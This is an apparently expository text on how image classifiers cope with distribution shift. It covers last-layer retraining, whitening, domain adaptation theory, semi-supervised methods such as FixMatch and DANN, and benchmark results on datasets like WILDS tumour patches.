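A model can lose robustness even when its pretrained features are frozen, because the final layer also learns from the reference data and can learn the wrong thing from good features. In Andreassen and colleagues' comparison, zero-shot CLIP had effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, but a CLIP model with frozen features and a final layer trained on ImageNet had none.

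In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) separated failures in the features from failures in the final layer by retraining the final layer on a small amount of shifted data. The resulting gain in accuracy on shifted data measures how much of the failure lay in the final layer.

In one test, each image combines a handwritten digit with a photograph. In the reference data, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a plane, but in the shifted data the pairing is random. The table gives the accuracy of classifying the photograph as a car or a plane on the shifted data, where guessing scores 50%.

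| Source of the features | Final layer trained on reference data | Final layer trained on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Training with labels | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Autoencoders, which compress and rebuild images | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Self-supervised learning | 51.3% | 86.1% |

With an ordinary final layer, all three kinds of feature look equally useless. Retraining shows that the two kinds learned without labels had captured the photograph, while those learned with labels had captured little beyond the digit. The digit alone predicted every label, so the network trained with labels could fit them without learning anything else. Such a perfect correlation is unusual, but Shi, Torr and colleagues also planted a strong correlation in tumour patches and satellite images, and report that features learned without labels did better there too.

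Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found better features in networks trained with labels. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs birds with misleading backgrounds. When the background matched the bird in 95% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. On test images with plain grey backgrounds, the same network scored 93.7%. Even when the background matched in every training image, switching to grey test backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94.0%.

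The network could therefore recognise the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the scenery. In the version where the scenery perfectly matched the type of bird, the network could fit the fine-tuning data from the scenery alone, so its bird features probably came from ImageNet.

Similar tests without pretraining show that a few counterexamples can be enough for a network to learn a second predictive feature. Kirichenko and colleagues joined digits to photographs of cars and trucks. A new final layer could still recover the photograph's class with high accuracy when the digit predicted the label in 99% of the training images, but not when it did so in 100%. For pairs of simpler images, the new layer could recover the class even at 100%.

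Deep Feature Reweighting aims to reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations. It keeps the trained features and fits a new final layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. It matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard tests of spurious correlation, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined it with CLIP pretraining.

The small dataset is the hardest part to get. Someone has to know which feature is spurious, label both it and the class in each image, and find enough examples of the rare groups. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this group-balanced subset as a requirement of the method. Kirichenko and colleagues also got significantly better results with held-out images than with images the network had already trained on. For the tumour classifier, a developer would need slides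 of tumour and normal tissue, each in both dark and pale stains.

Retraining the final layer can't restore information that earlier layers have discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes drop important attributes before the last layer. It reports that selecting features from every layer significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

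### Rescaling the features before probing

People can't label a spurious feature they haven't noticed. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, a 2026 paper by Holstege and colleagues, proposes a remedy that works without those labels. The remedy starts from a bias built into linear probing.

When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, many different weights will do. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the solution with the smallest weights that still keeps every example a fixed distance from the boundary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the features along their $j$-th principal direction, and $v_j$ is the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, training in effect minimises

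$$\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Relying on a direction with a variance of 25 therefore incurs a twenty-fifth of the penalty of relying equally on one with a variance of 1. If the features vary more with the background than with the bird, the classifier will rely more on the background, even when the bird predicts the label better.

Whitening removes the advantage that features get from larger scale by rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and none are correlated. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples with one reliable feature, one spurious feature on a scale five times as large, and many noise features. The spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in the training data and 50% in the test data. An ordinary probe relied on the spurious feature for most examples and used the noise features to fit the exceptions. After whitening, overall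 and worst-group accuracy were nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. With more noise features, accuracy fell but stayed well above the ordinary probe's.

Whitening helps only if the spurious feature lies in a high-variance direction. If the reliable feature varies most, whitening removes a useful preference for it. Whitening can also magnify noise when the number of features is close to the number of examples, so the variances are estimated with a method that limits this effect.

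### When labelled images are scarce

Many of these tests used tens of thousands of labelled images or more, which a hospital may not have. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) tried several of the methods with far fewer, using 1 to about 13 images per class for ImageNet, 1,370 to 25,931 camera-trap photographs, and 3,000 to 30,000 tumour patches. As Taori and colleagues recommend, they counted a method as an improvement only if both its effective robustness and its relative robustness (here, the gain over a standard self-supervised model) were above zero.

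On ImageNet, most methods helped. Zero-shot CLIP did so well that ignoring the few labelled images was often better. That would have been a mistake on the other two datasets, where zero-shot CLIP averaged 16.8% on photographs from new cameras and 51.6%, close to chance, on tumour patches from a new hospital.

Probing before fine-tuning did not reliably improve accuracy on shifted data. With CLIP on the camera-trap photographs, it lowered that accuracy by 6.1 points compared with the standard model, even when all the labelled images were used. On the tumour patches, it helped with the full training set but did not raise shifted accuracy with 15,000 patches.

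Only WiSE-FT with CLIP met the criterion on all three datasets at every size. On the tumour patches, however, Singh and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which gives the fine-tuned model without any averaging. That result supports fine-tuning CLIP but not mixing in its zero-shot weights, which were of little use because the zero-shot model could not do the task. Effective robustness is also a weak guide on these patches, since Singh and colleagues, like Miller and colleagues before them, found no close linear fit ($R^2$ of 0.50).

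### What each method keeps and what it needs

Each method preserves a different part of the model, and each depends on something that ordinary labelled reference data may not supply.

| Method | What it preserves | What it needs besides labelled reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | All the pretrained features | Features that already suit the task |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | Most of the pretrained features | Good features, though they can be less exact |
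| Weight averaging | Part of the zero-shot model's behaviour | A model that can already do the task zero-shot |
| Last-layer retraining | The features after fine-tuning | Held-out examples from every group, with the spurious feature labelled |
| Whitening | The information in the features, on a new scale | A spurious feature that lies in a high-variance direction |

Developers can't determine from reference accuracy whether these conditions hold or which training settings to use. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model with two learning rates and found that ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, while accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8. Raising the learning rate from a very low value to a moderate one increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8, which is the selection problem that Teney and colleagues described. Weight averaging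 reduces this risk, but finding the best $\alpha$ for a particular hospital still requires labelled slides from that hospital or a very similar one.

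## What unlabelled data can and cannot tell a learner

Unlabelled slides alone can't show which $\alpha$ is best for a particular hospital. They reveal $p(x)$, the mix of patches at that hospital, but no number of them reveals $p(y \mid x)$, the diagnosis that goes with each patch. Unlabelled data can therefore help only through an assumption that links $p(x)$ to $p(y \mid x)$.

### Two worlds with the same data

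Suppose that a new hospital's patches come in two shades of purple, light and dark, and that neither shade occurs at the training hospitals. The dark patches might contain tumour and the light ones might be normal, or the reverse. The labelled patches from the training hospitals would be the same in both cases, and so would the unlabelled patches from the new one.

A learner that receives the same data in both worlds produces the same classifier in both. That classifier labels each new patch correctly in one world and incorrectly in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. More unlabelled slides wouldn't help, because they would also look the same in both worlds.

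Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this argument into theorems covering every algorithm that has no labels from the shifted distribution. In one construction, the inputs are closely and evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, numbered in order. The reference distribution contains the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the shifted distribution contains the even-numbered ones. Every interval holds almost the same share of each set, but the even-numbered points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, one of these labellings gives at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more on the shifted distribution.

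Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no input occurs in both distributions, so none changes its label. Ben-David and colleagues show that covariate shift isn't enough, even if we also assume either that the inputs are similarly distributed or that some classifier of the chosen type does well on both distributions. Those two additional assumptions together are enough, even for an algorithm that ignores the unlabelled data and only minimises its reference error.

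These are worst-case results. They show that some labelling defeats each algorithm, but not that such labellings are common in practice.

The same paper shows how a sensible use of unlabelled data can backfire. A developer can give more weight to the reference examples that resemble the new data. Suppose the reference inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 everywhere else. The classifier predicts 1 below a single cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off on the reference data is 0.7, which misclassifies only the inputs above 0.9.

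Now suppose all the shifted inputs lie above 0.9. The learner's data are the same whether these inputs keep the label 1 or their label has changed to 0. If they keep the label 1, the original classifier gets them all wrong, while reweighting moves the cut-off to the top of the range and gets them all right. If their label has changed to 0, the results are reversed.

### Why causal direction matters

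Whether $p(x)$ is likely to contain information about $p(y \mid x)$ depends partly on whether $x$ causes $y$ or $y$ causes $x$, as Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012. If the task is to predict lung disease from smoking history, the input causes the label. Surveying a million more people about their smoking would show how much people smoke, but not how smoking affects their lungs. If the process that generates the inputs is independent of the process that turns them into labels, knowing more about one reveals nothing about the other.

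In the tumour task, the label is closer to being the cause, because a tumour changes how tissue looks. The distribution of patches is then a mixture:

$$p(x) = p(y=0)\,p(x \mid y=0) + p(y=1)\,p(x \mid y=1).$$

If tumour and normal tissue look different enough, the mixture has two separate peaks. Unlabelled patches show where the peaks are, and a few labelled ones can show which peak is tumour. However, the peaks may have another cause, such as a difference in stain between two laboratories, which may separate the patches more clearly than diagnosis does.

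Unlabelled data can also help when $p(y \mid x)$ is fixed and the input distribution carries no information about it. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) describes a learner that must return a simple classifier, such as a straight boundary, that can't fit all the data. Many boundaries may be equally good on the reference data but make their errors in different places. Unlabelled data from the new setting show where inputs are common there, and so which errors matter most. The learner can label the new inputs by their nearest labelled neighbours and then fit the boundary to them.

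This requires enough labelled data for the neighbours to be informative. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled, and the learner needs no more labelled examples than in an ordinary task.

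### Classes that form clusters

Semi-supervised methods usually assume that inputs of the same class lie close together, with few inputs near the boundary between classes. Ben-David gives a precise version. Let $l(x)$ be the correct label, 0 or 1. For every $k > 0$,

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\text{some } x' \text{ has } |l(x) - l(x')| > k\,\lVert x - x'\rVert\big] \le b(k).$$

Opposite labels differ by 1, so the left side is the fraction of inputs that have an oppositely labelled point within a distance of $1/k$. For $k = 10$, at most a fraction $b(10)$ of inputs have such a point within 0.1. If $b(k)$ falls quickly as $k$ grows, most inputs are far from the boundary, and an input's label is a good guide to the labels of its neighbours.

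Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, used this idea to train image classifiers with very few labels. Their method makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image $u_i$. It flips or slightly shifts the first copy, and heavily distorts the second, for example by changing its colours and masking part of it. If the model gives one class a probability of at least 0.95 on the first copy, that class becomes the image's pseudo-label, $\hat{q}_i$. Training then pushes the model to predict the same class on the distorted copy, $\mathcal{A}(u_i)$:

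$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\max q_i \ge 0.95\big]\; H\big(\hat{q}_i,\; p(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_i))\big).$$

Here $q_i$ is the list of class probabilities for the first copy, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the pseudo-label a high probability. Training adds this term to the usual loss on the labelled images.

Requiring both copies to get the same answer is called consistency. It assumes that the distortions don't change the class. As the model becomes more confident, more images pass the threshold, so labels can spread from the labelled examples to the rest of each cluster.

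How accurately labels spread to unlabelled data depends on which examples are labelled. Sohn and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with one labelled image per class and the same unlabelled images each time. Median accuracy was 78% when the labelled images were highly typical of their class, 65% when they were moderately typical, and 10% when they were outliers, which is chance for ten classes.

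The heavy distortion also matters. When the researchers replaced it with the mild kind, accuracy peaked at 45% and then gradually collapsed to 12%.

Retraining a model on its own wrong pseudo-labels can make it more confident in them. Suppose the training data include five patches with a particular appearance, three with tumour and two without, so the model gives this appearance a 60% probability of tumour. A new hospital has 95 unlabelled patches that look the same, all normal. The model labels all 95 as tumour. After retraining on all 100 patches, its estimate is 98/100, or 98%, whereas with the true labels it would have been 3%.

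A threshold of 0.95 would have excluded these patches, because the model was only 60% confident. In experiments by Sohn and colleagues, a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, which suggests that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their number. But under distribution shift, a model can be confident in wrong pseudo-labels, and the threshold will keep them because it tests only confidence.

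Unlabelled data from the reference distribution can also help with a new task if the two share some structure. In *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study a model in which the direction that separates the classes differs between tasks but always lies in the same small subspace. Pseudo-labels on the reference data help the learner find that subspace, but the learner still needs some labelled examples from the new task to find the right direction within the subspace.

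### Features that look the same in both places

Many unsupervised domain adaptation methods try to remove the differences between the two distributions. If a network's features for the new hospital's patches are indistinguishable from those for the old ones, a classifier trained on the old features might work on the new ones.

The best-known method of this kind, DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks), has three parts: an encoder $\phi$ that produces the features, a head $h$ that predicts the class, and a second head $h_{\text{dom}}$ that predicts which distribution $d$ an input came from. Training solves

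$$\min_{\phi,\,h}\;\max_{h_{\text{dom}}}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\ell(h(\phi(x)), y)\big] - c\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[\ell(h_{\text{dom}}(\phi(x)), d)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a classification loss and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second head tries to tell the hospitals apart, while the encoder tries to make that impossible without losing the information that $h$ needs for the diagnosis. Only the first term uses class labels, and they all come from the reference distribution.

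A bound on the shifted error motivates this approach. Leaving out a term for sample size, it is

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda^*.$$

The first term is again the error on the reference distribution. Like the earlier $d_1$, the divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares the input distributions, but only over sets on which two classifiers from the class $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest total error, $\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T$, that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve.

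DANN reduces the first two terms. Labelled reference data are enough to estimate the first, and unlabelled data from both distributions are enough to estimate the second. But $\lambda^*$ depends on the shifted labels, and changing the features can increase it.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with inputs on a line. The reference inputs are spread evenly from $-1$ to $0$, and those above $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ have the label 1. The shifted inputs are spread evenly from $1$ to $2$, and those below $\tfrac{3}{2}$ have the label 1. A classifier that predicts 1 between $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{3}{2}$ correctly labels every input in both distributions, so $\lambda^* = 0$.

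If the encoder adds 1 to every reference input and subtracts 1 from every shifted one, both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so their features match perfectly. But inputs with the label 1 lie in the upper half for the reference set and in the lower half for the shifted set. Each feature value has opposite labels in the two distributions, so any classifier is right in exactly one of them and its two errors add up to 1. A classifier with zero reference error therefore gets every shifted input wrong.

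A learner cannot detect this from the unlabelled data. Subtracting the shifted inputs from 2 instead would also have matched the two sets, and it would have put the labels in the right places, but the DANN objective gives both encoders the same score.

Matching feature distributions also causes errors when the class proportions differ. Suppose half the patches at the training hospitals contain tumour, but only a tenth at the new one. If the features have the same distribution in both places, the classifier predicts tumour equally often in both. Its error rate in each place is at least the gap between the predicted and true tumour rates, so the two error rates add up to at least 40%.

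Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound, which also covers imperfect matching:

$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(D_S^Y, D_T^Y) - d_{JS}(D_S^Z, D_T^Z)\big)^2.$$

$D^Y$ is the distribution of labels and $D^Z$ is the distribution of features. The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The bound applies when the labels differ by at least as much as the features. It can be very loose. With tumour rates of 50% and 10% and perfectly matched features, it gives a minimum total error of only about 7%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that match features while minimising reference error are "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ.

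The effect also appears in practice. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images with different class proportions. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the training images kept rising. This fits the theory, though unequal proportions may not be the only reason for the fall. A developer without labels from the new collection can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training.

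### Augmentations that connect two domains

A classifier can transfer between two distributions even if their features don't match. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, studied contrastive pretraining on unlabelled images from both distributions. This self-supervised method makes two randomly altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the encoder to give the two versions similar features and different images dissimilar ones. They then fine-tuned the network on labelled reference images only, and its accuracy under shift was competitive with DANN's.

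Yet the domains remained easy to tell apart. On DomainNet, a classifier predicted an image's style from the contrastive features with about 8% error, compared with 14% for DANN's features.

Shen and colleagues explain this with four kinds of image: clock sketches, butterfly sketches, clock photographs and butterfly photographs. Only the sketches have labels. Two kinds are connected if altered versions of them can look alike. A tight crop of a clock's edge, for example, might look much the same in a sketch and in a photograph. Let $\rho$ be the strength of the connection within one kind, $\alpha$ between styles of the same class, $\beta$ between classes in the same style, and $\gamma$ between kinds that differ in both. In a simplified version of contrastive training, the strength of each possible feature is

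$$\begin{aligned}
\text{class:}&\quad \rho + \alpha - \beta - \gamma,\\
\text{style:}&\quad \rho - \alpha + \beta - \gamma,\\
\text{mixed:}&\quad \rho - \alpha - \beta + \gamma.
\end{aligned}$$

The mixed feature is positive for clock sketches and butterfly photographs and negative for the other two kinds. The encoder can represent only two of these three features, so it keeps the two strongest. The table uses invented connection strengths, with $\rho = 10$ in both cases.

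| Feature | $\alpha = 4,\ \beta = 3,\ \gamma = 1$ | $\alpha = 1,\ \beta = 4,\ \gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 10 (kept) | 4 (dropped) |
| Style | 8 (kept) | 10 (kept) |
| Mixed | 4 (dropped) | 8 (kept) |

In the first case, a classifier trained on sketches uses the class feature, which has the same meaning in photographs. The style feature doesn't vary among the sketches, so the classifier ignores it. In the second case, only the mixed feature separates clock sketches from butterfly sketches. Its sign is reversed in photographs, so the classifier gets every photograph wrong.

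The method therefore needs $\rho$ to be larger than $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and both of these to be larger than $\gamma$. An alteration should be more likely to change only the class or only the style than to change both. For tumour patches, random colour changes might make different stains overlap, but if they can't imitate the new hospital's stain, $\alpha$ may be too small.

Shen and colleagues estimated these strengths for real images by measuring how often a classifier confused each pair of kinds. The estimates met the condition, and the ratios $\alpha/\gamma$ and $\beta/\gamma$ explained much of the variation in accuracy across 12 pairs of DomainNet styles ($R^2$ of 0.78). They also pretrained only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognise, which removed most of the images that connect the domains. Accuracy under shift was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random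 subsets of the same size.

The second test is stronger evidence because it changes the connections directly instead of fitting a curve to 12 points. But estimating $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ requires class labels in both domains, so a developer with only unlabelled images from the new hospital can't check the condition this way.

### Change in small steps

A learner may be able to adapt to a shift that is too large to handle at once if the shift happens gradually and the learner has unlabelled data from each stage. Kumar, Ma and Liang analysed this case in 2020. In their method, gradual self-training, a model labels data from the next stage, trains on those pseudo-labels, and repeats this until it reaches the final stage.

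A one-dimensional example shows why the steps matter. Suppose each patch has a darkness score. At the training hospitals, normal patches score between $-1$ and $1$ and tumour patches between 3 and 5, so the classifier predicts tumour above 2. A change of dye then raises every score by 3, so normal patches score between 2 and 4 and tumour patches between 6 and 8. None falls below the cut-off, so the classifier labels every patch as tumour. Retraining on those labels can't help, because none of them is normal.

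Suppose instead that the scores rise by 1.5 in each of two steps. After each step, the classifier resets its cut-off to the midpoint between the average scores of its two pseudo-labelled groups. Normal and tumour patches are equally common.

| Stage | Normal patches | Tumour patches | Cut-off before retraining | Normal patches labelled as tumour | Cut-off after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
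| After the first rise | 0.5 to 2.5 | 4.5 to 6.5 | 2.00 | 25% | 3.05 |
| After the second rise | 2 to 4 | 6 to 8 | 3.05 | 47.5% | 4.20 |

After each round of retraining, the new cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. Retraining works despite many wrong pseudo-labels because a simple cut-off can't reproduce them all, and the gap between the classes moves it to the right place. A more flexible model could have memorised the mistakes. Kumar, Ma and Liang likewise found that regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its pseudo-labels, is essential to the method.

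They assumed that each stage is close to the last in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the next. Under this and other conditions, they proved a bound on the final error in settings where adapting directly can fail completely. The bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, because mistakes at one stage can lead to more at the next. If the error could double at each step, a 1% error could reach 32% after five steps. On gradually rotated digits and on portraits taken over many years, adapting step by step was more accurate than adapting directly to the final data.

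The assumption suits slow changes, such as ageing equipment or shifting fashions in photographs. Moving to a new hospital usually involves no intermediate stages, and a new scanner can change every image overnight. A learner also cannot tell from gradual change in the inputs whether the criteria for a diagnosis have changed.

### Shedding a spurious feature

The assumptions so far mostly concern inputs that look different, but unlabelled data can sometimes also correct a spurious correlation, which pretraining often leaves in place. Chen and colleagues proved in 2020 that self-training can do this in a linear model. The proof assumes that the spurious feature is unrelated to the label in the new data and normally distributed there, and that the starting classifier is reasonably accurate on those data.

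Consider a simplified case with two features. The first is reliable and always equals the label, $-1$ or $1$. The second, $z$, was correlated with the label in the reference data, so the classifier gives it half as much weight as the first. In the new data, $z$ is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier predicts the sign of

$$y + 0.5z.$$

It is wrong only when $z$ is beyond 2 in the direction opposite to the label, which happens 2.3% of the time. Refitting the weights to these pseudo-labels by least squares gives 0.954 for the reliable feature and 0.108 for $z$, so the relative weight of $z$ falls from 0.5 to 0.11. A mistake now requires $z$ beyond 8.8, which almost never happens, so the next refit reduces the weight to almost zero.

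The outcome changes if $z$ can only be $-1$ or $1$, with equal probability. A classifier that starts with a weight of 0.5 on $z$ still drops it. If the starting weight is 1.5, the pseudo-label always has the same sign as $z$, so refitting gives all the weight to $z$ and none to the reliable feature. Accuracy stays at 50%, even though the classifier now fits the pseudo-labels perfectly.

Self-training can reduce a model's dependence on a spurious feature where more reference data can't, because the new data no longer contain the correlation between that feature and the label. But this works only if the spurious feature doesn't form clusters that outweigh those of the classes. Photographs of birds over land and over water may not meet this condition, since the two backgrounds also form clusters. Self-training could then make a model that relies mainly on the background more dependent on it.

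### Estimating accuracy without labels

A learner can also use unlabelled data to estimate how accurate an existing classifier is in the new setting, without trying to improve it. This also requires an assumption. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in the new setting can be determined only if the assumptions also determine $p(y \mid x)$ there. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

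For example, suppose half the patches at the training hospitals contain tumour, and 90% of tumour patches and 30% of normal patches are dark. A classifier that labels dark patches as tumour and the rest as normal is 80% accurate there. At a new hospital, 36% of the unlabelled patches are dark, compared with 60% at the training hospitals. Either of two changes could explain this difference.

| | Covariate shift: $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed | Label shift: $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed |
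|---|---|---|
| Patches that contain tumour | 35% | 10% |
| Dark patches that contain tumour | 75% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 83% | 72% |

The same data are consistent with either a rise or a fall in accuracy. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with normal distributions, where a method that is right under covariate shift must be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

They still propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It uses held-out reference data to find a confidence threshold where the share of examples below it equals the classifier's error rate. For a classifier with 20% error, a fifth of the reference examples fall below the threshold. If 35% of the unlabelled shifted examples fall below the same threshold, the estimated error under shift is 35%. The method relies on the threshold working for both the reference data and the shifted data.

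On natural shifts from ImageNet, the estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 6.2 points for a method based on how often two models disagree. On the satellite images from *WILDS*, they differed by an average of 2.7 points. The estimates were much less reliable when the new data contained kinds of object absent from training, such as unfamiliar types within a broad class of animals. On four such tests, their average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

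Garg and colleagues also prove that the method works in a simple model where only the strength of a spurious correlation changes. But the method can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the new data.

A small number of labels can settle questions that unlabelled data leaves open. In the example with dark patches, a pathologist could label 300 patches chosen at random from the new hospital. The standard error of the measured accuracy would be at most about 2.6 points, which is small enough to tell 72% from 83%.

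## How methods that use unlabelled data have performed

Unlabelled data have helped most reliably when they came from the same distribution as the labelled data, as semi-supervised learning assumes. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image network on 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and treated another 41,000 as unlabelled. The error rate was 20.3% with the labelled images alone and 13.1% with the best of five methods that also used the unlabelled images. On SVHN, a collection of digit images, adding unlabelled data to 1,000 labelled images lowered the error rate from 12.8% to 5.4%.

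These gains are smaller than those in earlier papers because Oliver and colleagues put as much effort into tuning the network trained only on labelled data as into tuning the other methods. An earlier paper reported that one method, the Π-Model, cut the error from 34.9% to 12.4%. With equal tuning, it cut the error from 20.3% to 16.4%.

Noisy Student, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a teacher network on labelled images and then uses it to assign pseudo-labels to unlabelled ones. A student network trains on heavily distorted versions of both sets. The student then becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats a few times. Xie and colleagues took their labelled images from ImageNet and their unlabelled ones from JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images. The method improved accuracy on ImageNet, so the unlabelled images don't have to come from the same collection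 as the labelled ones.

### Unlabelled images from other classes

A larger collection is also more likely to contain things that the classifier has no label for. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a developer who has a few photographs of each of ten people and adds a large set of unlabelled faces, almost none of which will belong to those ten people.

To measure the effect of mismatched classes, researchers trained networks to distinguish the six animal classes in CIFAR-10, with 400 labelled images of each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of those were among the six animals. When the classes overlapped too little, adding unlabelled images could make the network less accurate than training without them. An image of a truck, for example, has no correct label among the six animals, so any pseudo-label it receives is wrong.

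Oliver and colleagues did not retune the methods for each degree of overlap, and they note that doing so might have reduced the harm. But retuning also requires labelled data. They use a general statistical bound to calculate that a developer needs nearly 20,000 labelled validation images to be 95% confident that a measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true rate. The methods' error rates often differed by about a point or less, and a developer with 20,000 labelled images would do better to use them for training than for validation.

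### Small worst-case perturbations

Unlabelled data have also been effective against adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image chosen to cause an error. Unlike a change of hospital, this problem involves underlying images that still come from the reference distribution. The error rate under attack is at most the ordinary error rate plus the share of images whose predicted class an attacker can change, and measuring that share requires no labels. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, trained networks on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under a standard attack was 32.5% without unlabelled data, 54.1% with 32,000 unlabelled images added, and 55.5% when those added images had their true labels. It was 48.6% when the unlabelled images came from an uncurated web collection instead. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021),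 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, prove for a simplified model that unlabelled images from another domain can also improve robustness if the two domains are not too different.

### Eight datasets with realistic shifts

The broadest evidence here on shifts like a change of hospital comes from the extension of *WILDS*. Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its ten datasets and left the labelled data and scoring unchanged. Where possible, they trained with unlabelled examples from the shifted distribution, such as patches from the fifth hospital. The unlabelled camera-trap photographs came from 3,215 other cameras, not from the test cameras.

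The study compared seven methods against ordinary training on the labelled data, in more than 600 runs. For each method and dataset, it tried random settings and kept those that scored best on labelled validation data from neither the reference distribution nor the test distribution. For the tumour patches, the validation data came from the fourth hospital. This procedure does not use the test labels, but a developer following it needs labelled slides from one more hospital.

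The table gives the results under shift for the three image-classification datasets. The methods in all rows except the first used augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images, such as altered colours or a masked patch. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across the two distributions. SwAV is a self-supervised method that sorts features into clusters and trains the network to put altered versions of the same image into the same cluster. The last row gives the results of training on the true labels of the "unlabelled" images, which the researchers had for two of the datasets.

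| Training method | Tumour patches: accuracy at the new hospital | Satellite images: accuracy in the worst region, later years | Camera traps: macro F1 at new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only, no augmentation | 70.8% | 33.7% | 30.6 |
| Labelled data only | 82.0% | 34.8% | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-labels, updated with every batch | 67.7% | 33.7% | 30.3 |
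| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 32.1 |
| SwAV pretraining | 91.4% | 36.3% | 29.0 |
| True labels for the extra images | – | 58.7% | 44.0 |

On the tumour task, a network pretrained with SwAV was nearly as accurate at the new hospital as at the training hospitals, where it scored 92.3%. Its accuracy at the new hospital also varied less across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 7.4 for ordinary training. Simple pseudo-labelling with the same unlabelled patches did worse than training without them.

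Unlabelled data account for only part of the improvement. Augmentation alone raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, about half of the total gain to 91.4%. Its random colour changes imitate differences between staining protocols, so a developer who knows how hospitals differ can use some of that knowledge in training without any slides from the new hospital. Broad pretraining is another option, and the best pretrained model in Liu and colleagues' tests reached 93.9% at the new hospital. The networks differ, so the 2.5-point gap doesn't show that broad pretraining is better than using unlabelled slides.

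On the satellite images, Noisy Student gained 3 points, while using true labels for the same images gained 24. On the camera-trap images, no method did better than ordinary training.

The methods had no clear successes on the other five datasets either. Predictions of wealth from satellite images of new countries had a correlation of 0.49 with the true values under ordinary training, 0.45 with SwAV and 0.30 with FixMatch. Pseudo-labelling lowered the score for finding wheat heads in photographs of fields from 50.5 to 42.7, and the score for predicting the activity of molecules from 28.3 to 19.7. On online comments and product reviews, the methods did about as well as ordinary training.

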